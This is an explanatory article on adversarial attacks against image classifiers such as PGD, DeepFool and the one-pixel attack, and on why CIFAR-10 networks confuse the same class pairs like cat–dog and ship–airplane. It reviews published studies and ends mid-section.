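# Why adversarial images are misclassified into the same class pairs by different classifiers

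## Adversarial images, confusion matrices and decision boundaries

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, or generated from scratch, so that a classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the original class. Researchers have studied such images since 2013, mostly to learn how often classifiers mislabel them. Fewer studies count which wrong labels the classifiers give, and these show that the errors are spread unevenly across classes. Classifiers tend to label altered images of cats as dogs, automobiles as trucks and ships as airplanes, and networks of quite different design often make the same errors.

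*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) shows a few extreme cases in which every tested network classified a picture correctly before an attack and assigned it to the same wrong class afterward. A picture of a ship in the air was classified as an airplane, and pictures of a golf cart and an ambulance, both labeled "car", were classified as trucks. One can guess the reason from these pictures. It is less obvious why an altered cat should be classified as a dog rather than a frog or a truck, since most altered cats look like ordinary cats.

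### Pictures, networks and attacks

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour pictures of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The test set, which is not used in training, holds 1,000 pictures of each class. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the classes as mutually exclusive. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickups, so overlapping definitions do not explain why classifiers confuse the two.

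A neural network turns the 3,072 numbers of such a picture (three colour values per pixel) into ten scores, one per class, called logits and written z. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer, and the class with the second-highest is the runner-up. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities that add up to one.

An attacker adds a perturbation, a small change to the pixel values, limited by a budget ε. Under the most common rule, no colour value may change by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one shift by up to eight units in either direction, which a person rarely notices. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

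The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test of a network's resistance. It needs access to the network's internals. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the original picture x. The next step is to compute, for every colour value, whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the network's loss L, a number that grows as the probability of the true class y falls. Every value then moves by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that has strayed further than ε from the original goes back to the limit; this is the "projection", written Π. The attacker repeats the cycle a set number of times:

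x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) )

For a targeted attack the sign flips, and each step lowers the loss for the chosen wrong class.

With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, the gradient has a form worth writing out:

∇L = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y)

An untargeted attack does not specify a target class, but its first step still tends to move the image towards the wrong classes that the network already rates as likely. This is because each wrong class k influences the step with a weight equal to p_k, the probability the network gives that class before the attack.

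On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. They also trained networks on PGD images, a procedure now called adversarial training, whereas a standard network trains only on ordinary images. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. Those accuracies are now out of date, but *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still tests its networks with PGD, using 100 steps and a budget of 4/255 on the much larger ImageNet collection.

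### Reading a confusion matrix

Accuracy after an attack measures how often a classifier fails, while a confusion matrix also shows which classes it predicts instead. The matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images with that combination. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example with four CIFAR-10 classes, 150 test images of each, and no attack. The training set held 400 images each of cats, dogs and automobiles but only 90 of trucks.

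| True class | automobile | truck | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 134 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| truck | 103 | 13 | 21 | 13 |
| cat | 20 | 2 | 60 | 68 |
| dog | 7 | 1 | 47 | 95 |

The small network behind this table misclassified 68 cats as dogs and 47 dogs as cats, a two-way confusion written cat↔dog. It misclassified 103 trucks as automobiles but only 2 automobiles as trucks, a one-sided confusion written truck→automobile. The likely cause is the shortage of trucks in training, which is a reason to check the training set before attributing a one-sided confusion to what trucks look like.

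Percentages from a confusion matrix can be shares of all images in a class or shares of only the misclassified ones. The cats that were classified as dogs are 45% of all cats (68 of 150) and 76% of the misclassified cats (68 of 90). The share of errors is more useful for studying where errors go, and it has a simple chance baseline. With ten classes, each of the nine wrong classes would receive one ninth of the errors, or 11.1%, if errors were spread evenly.

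A cell well above 11.1% does not by itself show a specific link between two classes, because images from many classes may be misclassified as the same one. In the table above, 20 cats and 7 dogs were also classified as automobiles. It therefore helps to compare a cell with the rest of its column as well as its row.

Networks seem more prone than people to such collecting classes. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared about 83,000 human responses with those of several networks on pictures from 16 categories. The pictures had ordinary distortions such as noise, rotation and reduced contrast, not adversarial ones. For each pair of classes, the paper measured the difference between how often the first was mistaken for the second and how often the second was mistaken for the first. People showed some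 difference in 71% of pairs and networks in 54%, but where a difference existed, it averaged 14.1 percentage points for networks and 4.2 for people. The average sizes are stronger evidence than the shares of pairs, because almost any non-zero difference counted towards the shares and a few stray clicks can produce one.

### The distance to a boundary

Geometry partly explains why an attack ends in one class rather than another. If a picture is treated as a point in a space with one dimension per colour value, a network divides that space into regions, one for each label. The boundary between two classes y and k consists of the points where their logits are equal, z_y = z_k. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) uses the same definition. The network's answer changes at this boundary only where no third class has a higher logit, so only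 those points form a true decision boundary.

For a linear classifier one can work out the distance to such a boundary exactly. Each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, z_k = w_k·x + b_k. Suppose the classifier gives x the label y, so that the gap z_y − z_k is positive. A perturbation r changes this gap by (w_y − w_k)·r. For a given length of r the gap shrinks fastest when r points exactly opposite to w_y − w_k, and it then shrinks by ‖w_y − w_k‖ for each unit of length. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap therefore has length

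(z_y − z_k) / ‖w_y − w_k‖

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula in an attack that computes an image's distance to the decision boundary for every wrong class and moves the image towards the nearest one.

Take a toy classifier with two inputs, three classes and no constants, and the input (1.5, 1).

| Class | Weights | Logit | Gap to cat | ‖w_cat − w_k‖ | Distance |
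|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 4 | | | |
| dog | (1, 2) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| ship | (−2, −1) | −4 | 8 | 4.47 | 1.79 |

The classifier labels the input "cat". The dog boundary is 0.35 away, at (1.25, 1.25), where both logits equal 3.75, and moving slightly past it changes the label to "dog". The ship boundary is about five times as far away, so the smallest perturbation that changes the label produces "dog", even though the attack has no target class.

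Limiting the size of the perturbation strengthens this effect because it can rule out some wrong classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that when the limit applies to each value separately, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute weight differences. In this example, the resulting distance is 0.25 for dog and 1.33 for ship. At any limit between those two numbers, "dog" is the only wrong answer a permitted perturbation can produce.

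The runner-up class is a good first guess at the class with the nearest boundary, but it can be wrong because the distance also depends on the formula's denominator, the rate at which the logit gap shrinks. A gap of 1 that shrinks by 4 per unit of distance closes after 0.25 units, while dog's gap of 0.5, which shrinks by 1.41 per unit, closes after about 0.35.

This analysis holds only locally for deep networks. Their logits are nonlinear in the input, so gradients replace the weights in the formula, and the resulting approximation is accurate only near the point where the gradients are computed. DeepFool therefore treats the network as linear, takes one step, and recomputes the logits and gradients at the new point, repeating until the label changes. The DeepFool paper notes that this procedure is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

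Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in two small networks and found it almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. The curved directions were largely the same from one picture to the next, and adversarial perturbations lay disproportionately along them. The perturbations kept 0.60 to 0.64 of their length when projected onto 200 shared curved directions, compared with 0.25 for random noise. A linear approximation of the boundary is therefore least reliable in the directions that adversarial perturbations tend to take, which is why later researchers measured distances to the boundary directly in deep networks.

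### Mistakes on unaltered pictures

Networks make mistakes without any attacker, and any account of adversarial mistakes needs those as a baseline. Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, trained six well-known architectures on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and recorded where the errors went. All six classified roughly 92 to 94% of the test pictures correctly. The percentage of each class that they got wrong varied a good deal more (Bennett and Min call the airplane and automobile classes "plane" and "car"):

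| Architecture | cat | dog | car | truck | plane | ship | frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| ResNet50 | 18.9 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 13.6 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| DenseNet161 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| MobileNet_V2 | 10.6 | 15.6 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Inception_V3 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 8.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

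Birds, deer and horses make up the rest, with error rates between 3.0 and 9.8%.

Bennett and Min identified the pairs by drawing an arrow from one class to another whenever at least 30% of the first class's errors landed in the second, compared with 11.1% expected by chance. In all six networks, arrows ran both ways between cat and dog and between car and truck, and one way from frog to cat. The result for plane and ship varied by network. ResNet50, GoogLeNet and DenseNet161 confused them both ways, while VGG16, MobileNet_V2 and Inception_V3 misclassified ships as planes more readily than the reverse.

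"One-sided" refers to shares of errors. VGG16 misclassified 36 of its 1,000 frogs, so 11 frogs classified as cats are enough for an arrow. It misclassified 152 cats. If 11 of those had been classified as frogs, the counts would be equal in both directions, but the 11 cats would be only 7% of cat errors, too few for an arrow. Cats are misclassified so often, and so often as dogs, that every other class has a small share of their errors. The frog→cat asymmetry may be real, but we can't establish that from the arrows.

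Bennett and Min also report a chi-squared test with a p-value close to 1 and conclude that error rates by class are the same across architectures, but their own table contradicts this. ResNet50 misclassified 189 cats and 100 dogs, while MobileNet_V2 misclassified 106 cats and 156 dogs. With 1,000 pictures per class, these differences are far too large to be chance. They probably ran the test on the rates instead of the counts, which would produce a p-value near 1. Networks that misclassify more cats tend to misclassify fewer dogs, and the total varies less, from 240 to 289 errors per 2,000 pictures. This is roughly what one would expect if cats and dogs were neighbouring classes in every network but the exact position of the boundary between them differed.

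They attribute the symmetric pairs, cat↔dog and car↔truck, to "morphological similarity", meaning that the objects have similar shapes, so every architecture has trouble telling them apart. They attribute the one-sided pairs, frog→cat and ship→plane, to "non-essential information interference", in which something outside the object, such as the background, determines the classifier's answer.

The evidence for this division is thin. Bennett and Min compared the ratio of the correct class's score to the wrong class's score in the two groups of errors, and the difference was not significant in a t-test. They tested the background hypothesis only on VGG16, and show two pictures of ships that it had misclassified as planes. In both, a saliency map, which marks the pixels with most influence on the classification, highlighted the background. After they blacked out small boxes around the top 5%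 of those pixels, leaving the ship untouched, VGG16 classified the pictures as ships. This indicates that the background mattered in those two pictures, but not how often that happens, and they report no control in which they blacked out boxes elsewhere. Frog→cat also fits the scheme poorly, since it appeared in all six networks while interference is supposed to vary between architectures.

The cat and dog classes in CIFAR-10 share more than an outline that a person would recognise. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with permuted pixels reached 57% accuracy, compared with 89% on natural pictures. A person can't make out an animal in a permuted picture, but the network still confused cats and dogs more than any other pair.

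### Three places to look for the cause

The pattern in adversarial mistakes could come from the images themselves. Cats and dogs may resemble each other in ways that any competent classifier picks up, including a person. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), people shown colour images of cats clicked "cat" 77.5% of the time and "dog" 11.7%, which was just over half of their wrong answers. VGG-16 had a very similar confusion matrix. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) also found that the matrices of its stronger networks were close to the human one. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 human judgments on the CIFAR-10 test set, about 51 per image. They chose this set partly because some of its images lie near the boundary between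 categories.

Networks trained to resist attack also confuse related pairs of classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found strong two-way confusions between similar classes across six datasets, including the digits 6 and 8 in photographs of house numbers. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (2019) found that three comparatively robust CIFAR-10 networks confused the same pairs, cat–dog, bird–deer and automobile–truck. The researchers attributed these errors to the training data because all the networks shared it, but networks with the same training data often share much of their design too, which could also explain the errors.

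The networks themselves may also influence which classes are confused. Architecture and training determine which patterns a network relies on and how it arranges the classes internally, so two networks with equal accuracy can put the same boundary in different places. Such differences could explain the inconsistent plane–ship pair, the shifting balance between cat and dog errors, and the tendency Caglar and colleagues found for networks to concentrate their errors in a few classes.

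Finally, the attack may shape the result. An untargeted attack with a small budget almost by definition ends in a nearby class, and an attack that may change only a single pixel searches a very different set of pictures from PGD. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) provides confusion matrices for 6,466 small architectures, each on clean pictures and under several attacks. The version of PGD it describes steers towards the class that the network rates least likely. Even so, its matrices need not be full of unlikely classes, because an attack can run out of budget before it reaches its target. In the toy example, a perturbation that heads straight for the ship boundary and stops after a distance of 1.2 leaves the cat labelled "dog".

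## The one-pixel attack and its cat–dog and ship–airplane pairs

The one-pixel attack changes one of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture and can give it any colour, whereas PGD slightly changes almost every colour value. Su, Vargas and Sakurai tested the attack on three networks in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017, revised 2019) and counted its successes for each class pair. It made the networks classify cats as dogs far more easily than as automobiles, and it often made them classify ships as airplanes but seldom airplanes as ships. Later experiments with similar attacks also found the cat–dog pair, but there is much less evidence for the ship–airplane asymmetry.

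### How the search finds a pixel

The attacker sees only the probabilities that the network gives to the ten classes, so there is no gradient to follow. Su and colleagues used differential evolution instead, a method that improves a pool of guesses by trial and error. Each guess consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random guesses. In every round it builds a rival to each guess from three others picked at random:

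rival = x₁ + F · (x₂ − x₃), with F = 0.5

If the three guesses place the pixel in columns 10, 20 and 14, the rival goes in column 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 13, and the same sum gives its row and its colours. (The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets. This is probably a slip, since it calls the formula the usual one, and the usual one takes a difference.)

The network then classifies the picture with the new guess's pixel in place. In a targeted attack, the new guess replaces the old one if it gives the target class a higher probability. At first the guesses are scattered, so the differences between them are large and the search takes large steps across the picture. The steps shrink as the guesses gather near a promising pixel. The search stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if the target class's probability passes 50%.

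The one-pixel attack takes between 12,400 and 20,000 queries on average, depending on the network. It changed the pixels' colour values by an average of 123 to 145 units out of a possible 255, so a person may well notice an odd dot on a cat but will still recognise the animal.

### Two test sets

The three networks were the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. All are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture to detect local patterns.

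The first experiment used a test set of 300,000 CIFAR-10 pictures from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The set included duplicates and pictures that had been rotated, clipped, blurred or given bad pixels. Su and colleagues sampled 500 pictures for each network and attacked each picture nine times, once for every wrong class. They counted the untargeted attack as successful if at least one of the nine attacks worked.

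The second experiment returned to the original test set, with 300 images for targeted attacks and 500 for separate untargeted attacks. It also used a shorter search of 300 candidates and 50 rounds to save time, and slightly modified versions of AllConv and NiN.

| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle set: targeted attacks that succeeded | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Kaggle set: pictures that reached at least one target | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
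| Original set: targeted attacks that succeeded | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |
| Original set: pictures that reached at least one target | 22.67% | 32.00% | 30.33% |
| Original set: untargeted attacks that succeeded | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

Su and colleagues attribute the lower rates on the original set to its cleaner pictures, which the networks classify more accurately and with more confidence. The shorter search may also have lowered the rates, although they observed that the successful attacks on the Kaggle pictures all worked early in the search.

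Su and colleagues also selected pictures differently in the two experiments. On the original set, they attacked only pictures that the network had classified correctly. On the Kaggle set, they attacked all pictures and apparently took the network's own prediction as the true label. A cat that the network already mistook for a dog would then be labeled "dog", and it would probably lie close to the cat boundary. An attack that made the network classify it as a cat would count as dog→cat, even though it corrected a mistake. Since ordinary errors are concentrated in this pair, the Kaggle counts for it are probably somewhat too high.

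### Which classes the pictures reached

Heat maps show the results by class pair as confusion matrices of successful attacks, coloured by count. On the Kaggle set, cats were easy to turn into dogs but very hard to turn into automobiles. Most pairs were about as frequent in one direction as in the other. Su and colleagues name two whole classes as exceptions: deer on AllConv, and ships on NiN, which were easy to turn into other classes but hard to produce from them. On the original set, they again found dog–cat among the vulnerable pairs, and they note that ship→airplane was very frequent but airplane→ship was not.

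| Observation | Test set | Network | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat→dog easy, cat→automobile rare | Kaggle | none singled out | targeted |
| Ships easy to leave, hard to reach | Kaggle | NiN | targeted |
| Deer unbalanced, direction not stated | Kaggle | AllConv | targeted |
| Dog–cat among the vulnerable pairs | original | none singled out | targeted and untargeted |
| ship→airplane frequent, airplane→ship not | original | not stated | targeted and untargeted, discussed together |

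Su and colleagues write that the exceptions on the Kaggle set "are not shared between the networks" and conclude that their cause is not shared either. All three networks were trained on CIFAR-10, so if something about ship images made it easy to get them misclassified and hard to get other images classified as ships, the imbalance should have appeared on AllConv and VGG16 as well. It did not, which suggests that it came from NiN's decision boundaries.

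The ship→airplane result may reflect the same imbalance. On NiN, ships were easy to turn into other classes, and Su and colleagues mention both trucks and airplanes. If the ship→airplane result on the original set also came from NiN, the imbalance would explain it without any special link between ships and airplanes. Ship→airplane would be more common than airplane→ship simply because attacks often turned ships into other classes but rarely turned other classes into ships.

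Class pairs are also only tendencies. Different one-pixel changes to one picture of a dog made AllConv classify it as each of the nine other classes, with a probability of about 100% each time.

### Why a shared boundary can give a one-way pair

The ship and airplane classes share one boundary, so if images cross it mostly in one direction, the reason must be where the images lie relative to it. Su and colleagues suggest this, pointing to the shape of the boundary and how close natural images are to it.

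Distance from the boundary alone can produce the effect. Suppose five ships lie 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.6 and 2.1 from the boundary, and five airplanes lie 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.4 from it on the other side.

| Distance the attack can cover | Ships that become airplanes | Airplanes that become ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1.5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All three rows use the same boundary and the same pictures, and only the strength of the attack differs. With a weak attack, pictures of one class are misclassified as the other, but never the reverse. With a stronger attack, errors occur in both directions but more often in one, and with a very strong attack they are equally common in both.

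The direction to the boundary also matters, especially for an attack that may change only one pixel. For example, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a ship and an airplane could both lie 0.5 from the boundary. The ship's shortest path across changes one colour value by 0.5, which a one-pixel attack can do. The airplane's shortest path changes 100 colour values by 0.05 each, which is also a distance of √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5. But a pixel has only three colour values, and changing all three by the full range of 1 covers only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of the required 0.5, so no one-pixel change can turn this airplane into a ship.

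PGD would produce the opposite result with the same two pictures and the same boundary. With a budget of 13/255, or about 0.051, it can shift all 100 values far enough to move the airplane across the boundary, but it can change the one value that matters for the ship by only a tenth of the amount needed. PGD would therefore give airplane→ship, while the one-pixel attack would give ship→airplane. The example requires a boundary that faces a different way near the ship than near the airplane, so the boundary can't be flat. Fawzi and colleagues found that real boundaries are clearly curved in some directions.

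A third class can also make a targeted attack fail. To turn an airplane into a ship, the attack must make "ship" score higher than all nine other classes, but the image may enter the bird region first and stay there. Su and colleagues did not count such cases as successes. An airplane image could therefore be as close as any ship image to a tie between the two classes and still never be classified as a ship.

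Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, studied the ship–airplane boundary more directly. They trained a network on only the airplanes and ships of CIFAR-10, and it classified 84.2% of test pictures correctly. They then computed the closest boundary point to each picture. For many ships misclassified as airplanes, the pixels that mattered most in correcting the mistake covered the ship's prow. So the direction to the boundary depended partly on the object itself, at least for that network's mistakes. Comparing how far ships and airplanes lie from the boundary would test the distance explanation, but they do not report that comparison.

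They also report that the directions for correcting mistakes span only 162 dimensions one way and 170 the other, out of a possible 2,304. The small number of mistakes could explain this even if the boundary isn't simple. An accuracy of 84.2% on 2,000 test pictures leaves only about 316 mistakes in total, and a set of directions can't span more dimensions than it has members.

### Small numbers behind the ship–airplane pair

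The success rates on the original test set look less solid when converted to counts. Each network was attacked 2,700 times, with nine targets for each of 300 pictures. Success rates of 3.56% to 6.00% give about 96 successes on AllConv, 133 on NiN and 162 on VGG16. A heat map has 90 off-diagonal cells, so each cell holds between one and two successes on average. The untargeted attacks add about 113 successes on AllConv, 176 on NiN and 157 on VGG16.

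With counts this low, a lopsided pair can easily arise by chance. If both directions are equally likely, a pair with seven successes will split 6 to 1 or worse one time in eight, and a pair with six will split 6 to 0 one time in 32. There are 45 pairs on each of three networks, so a search for the most uneven pair could well find a split like that. Uneven sampling can also skew the counts, because the heat maps show numbers of pictures rather than rates. A random draw of 300 pictures contains about 30 of each class, but 35 ships and 25 airplanes would not be unusual.

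Su and colleagues call ship→airplane "very frequent", which suggests a cell well above the average, but they give no count. The near-symmetry of the other pairs is weak evidence because when most cells hold zero, one or two pictures, the counts in the two directions will be similar whatever the boundaries look like.

The Kaggle counts are more reliable, with about 892, 1,042 and 769 successes, or roughly nine to twelve per cell. The imbalance of the whole ship class on NiN is therefore better supported than the ship→airplane pair, although one vulnerable ship image can contribute as many as nine successes to its row. Ordinary errors are also inconclusive. Bennett and Min's VGG16 had an arrow from ship to plane, but their arrows compare shares of errors, and the model misclassified more than twice as many planes as ships.

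The cat–dog pair appeared on both test sets and again in the experiments that followed, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on any one of these cells.

### Heat maps as maps of distance

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, repeated the experiment with five pixels and no target class. To favour small colour changes, they had the search minimise 0.25 times the probability of the true class plus 0.75 times the average colour change. The colour values of the altered pixels changed by only about 15 to 25 units on average. The attack still succeeded on about 72% of 500 pictures on AllConv, 78% on NiN and between 56% and 61% on VGG16.

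The search does not favour any particular wrong class, so Su and colleagues expect each picture to end up in the nearest one. They therefore treat the heat map as an indirect measure of the distances between classes. By this measure, cats are close to dogs on all three networks and with every search setting tested. The maps were again roughly symmetric.

This reading is reasonable for filled cells but misleading for empty ones. An untargeted attack records only the class that an image reaches first. If every cat image were 0.3 away from "dog" and 0.4 away from "frog", the cat→frog cell would be empty even though "frog" was nearly as close as "dog". Targeted attacks avoid this problem because they try every class in turn. A heat map with unequal counts in the two directions also can't be a map of ordinary distances, which are the same both ways.

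Su and colleagues suggest that an attacker who wants AllConv to classify an airplane as a truck would find it easier to turn the airplane into a ship first and then turn the ship into a truck. They infer this from the counts in the map, and it may not work as well as they expect. An airplane that has only just crossed into the ship region lies at the edge of that region, and its distance to "truck" may be quite different from that of an ordinary ship.

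The first step of the suggested route is airplane→ship, the direction that was supposed to be rare. On AllConv, with five pixels, it was evidently common enough to recommend. This makes it harder to treat the one-way pair from 2017 as a general fact about ships and airplanes.

### Pixels on the object and pixels around it

The location of the altered pixel also affects the pattern. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) divided 500 CIFAR-10 test pictures into foreground and background using GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its surroundings with some help from a person. They then ran the one-pixel search on the whole picture, on the foreground alone and on the background alone.

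| Network and attack | Whole picture | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv, untargeted | 12.80% | 11.80% | 6.20% |
| NiN, untargeted | 21.00% | 19.20% | 9.80% |
| VGG-16, untargeted | 43.40% | 41.60% | 18.20% |
| AllConv, targeted | 2.93% | 2.91% | 1.78% |
| NiN, targeted | 5.91% | 5.56% | 2.71% |
| VGG-16, targeted | 22.78% | 22.33% | 8.82% |

Attacks restricted to pixels on the object succeeded almost as often as unrestricted ones, while attacks restricted to the background succeeded about half as often. When the attack could change any pixel, some class pairs stood out clearly. On VGG-16, for example, dogs were easy to turn into cats and very hard to turn into ships. Most of these pairs still stood out when the pixel had to lie on the object, but they no longer differed much from the rest when it had to lie in the background.

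For AllConv and NiN, this disappearance may only reflect a lack of data. In 4,500 targeted attacks on each network, the background search succeeded about 80 times on AllConv and 122 times on NiN, again about one per cell. VGG-16 is a better test because its roughly 397 background successes are enough for a strong pair to show.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the vulnerable directions lie mostly in the part of the picture that carries its meaning. This fits the idea that the cat and dog classes share features of the animals themselves. The one-pixel attack is a poor test of whether sea and sky cause classifiers to confuse ships with airplanes, because changing one pixel of the sea leaves the rest of the sea unchanged.

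Their results also show how unstable the unbalanced classes are. The hardest classes to reach were birds on AllConv, trucks on NiN and ships on VGG-16, whereas in 2017 ships were hard to reach on NiN. Success rates on the original test set also changed. Targeted attacks on VGG-16 succeeded 6.00% of the time in 2017 and 22.78% of the time in their experiments, while the untargeted rate on AllConv fell from 22.60% to 12.80%. Different search settings account for some of this, but they can hardly explain why one network became more vulnerable and another less. Networks with the same design probably differ a good deal between training runs.

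### Later attacks and newer networks

*One-Index Vector Quantization Based Adversarial Attack on Image Classification* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) moved the attack from pixels to compressed files. Vector quantization compresses a picture by cutting it into small blocks and storing, for each one, the number of a similar patch in a fixed codebook. The attack changes the stored entry for one block, so the decompressed picture shows a wrong patch in one place. It again uses differential evolution to choose the block and its new entry. In tests with 500 pictures, the attack fooled a ResNet 44.8% of the time, NiN 56.4% and VGG16 52.8%.

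The heat maps showed cats misclassified as dogs and dogs as cats, but hardly any cats misclassified as automobiles. Fan and colleagues attribute this to similar outlines, which they think produce similar features in the convolutional layers. But the heat maps don't show whether the cause is outline, fur, or something else cats and dogs share, and the network trained on images with permuted pixels confused the two even though those images had no recognizable outlines.

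Ships were again easy to turn into other classes, and this time so were deer. These were the two unbalanced classes in 2017, although Su and colleagues do not say in which direction deer were unbalanced. The attack seems to have often turned images into birds and automobiles, though the wording is ambiguous. None of this singles out ship→airplane, and Fan and colleagues print an example of the reverse, an airplane that NiN labelled "ship" with a probability of 95.76%.

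The pairs also stand out less when the targeted attack is stronger, and no pair stands out in the heat map once the attack can turn any class into any other. *Pixle* (Ponponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) reports three targeted attacks on a ResNet18, using 20 pictures from each CIFAR-10 class. The one-pixel method, which was allowed to change five pixels, failed on most class pairs. An attack that draws coloured curves over the picture succeeded every time on about half of them. The paper's own attack, which copies pixels from one part of the picture to another, succeeded every time on almost all pairs. In untargeted tests on the same network, it changed about 27 pixels on average, compared with five for the one-pixel method and about 38 for the curves.

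The networks in this line of work, such as AllConv, NiN and VGG16, all date from the early years of deep learning. The versions that Su and colleagues attacked on the Kaggle set classified only 85% to 88% of its pictures correctly, while Bennett and Min's VGG16 reached more than 92% on the cleaner original set. Later work confirms only that changing one or a few places in a picture makes small convolutional networks mistake cats for dogs and dogs for cats more easily than for most other things.

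Nearly all the evidence on one-pixel attacks comes from convolutional networks, according to *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which examined 32 studies published between 2017 and early 2026. The review found virtually no standardized measurements on vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and compare all of them with one another, or on the image encoders of models that handle both pictures and text. Morshed and colleagues warn against inferring from this gap that the newer networks are more or less vulnerable.

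## Seventeen networks trained to resist attack

Su and colleagues tried the one-pixel attack on three networks that had not been trained to resist attacks. Adversarially trained networks are a stricter test of whether errors favour certain class pairs, because a small perturbation can reach fewer wrong classes. For *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues collected 19 such networks from earlier publications and attacked each one on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The errors again fell mostly within certain pairs of classes, about equally in both directions. This is partly because their attack favours the runner-up class, but animals and vehicles were also rarely confused in a separate experiment that targeted every wrong class in turn.

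### The pictures that fail everywhere

The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 8/255, 100 steps and full access to each network's internals. They used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that needs no hand-picked step size. It starts with large steps, halves them whenever progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*).

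Two of the 19 networks had almost no resistance to strong attacks, so Schwinn and colleagues left them out of the count. The other 17 classified between 47% and 64% of the pictures correctly under attack. All 17 were right on 3,319 pictures and all 17 were wrong on 2,471. On the remaining 4,210, some networks were right and others were wrong.

This is far more agreement than chance would produce. On average, the networks classified 56% of the attacked pictures correctly. If they failed independently, we would expect all 17 to be right on fewer than one picture in 10,000 (0.56 to the power of 17 is about 0.00005), and all 17 to be wrong on even fewer. Some of the agreement isn't caused by the attack, because the failures include pictures that the networks misclassify even when unaltered. The networks often classified attacked pictures of planes, cars, horses, ships and trucks correctly, but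 mostly misclassified those of birds, cats, deer and dogs.

Schwinn and colleagues also averaged the networks' confusion matrices. A few of the error cells were large and the rest small, and the matrix was largely symmetric. The large cells included cat↔dog and car↔truck, which they describe as semantically meaningful pairs. They also included plane↔ship, deer↔frog and deer↔bird, which they attribute to similar backgrounds. Planes and ships were mistaken for each other in both directions, whereas the one-pixel attack on the same test set caused ships to be classified as airplanes much more often than the reverse.

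However, averaging across networks can hide imbalances in their errors. Bennett and Min's ResNet50 misclassified far more cats than dogs and their MobileNet_V2 did the reverse, so the average of the two, 148 cats and 128 dogs, is more balanced than either network's results. A single network's errors can also be balanced. Without any attack, the ten-class classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) mistook 67 dogs for cats and 66 cats for dogs.

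### How the loss favours the runner-up

Auto-PGD changes a picture so as to raise a loss, and the choice of loss affects which wrong class it reaches. Schwinn and colleagues used the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which Croce and Hein designed so that multiplying all the logits by a constant makes no difference:

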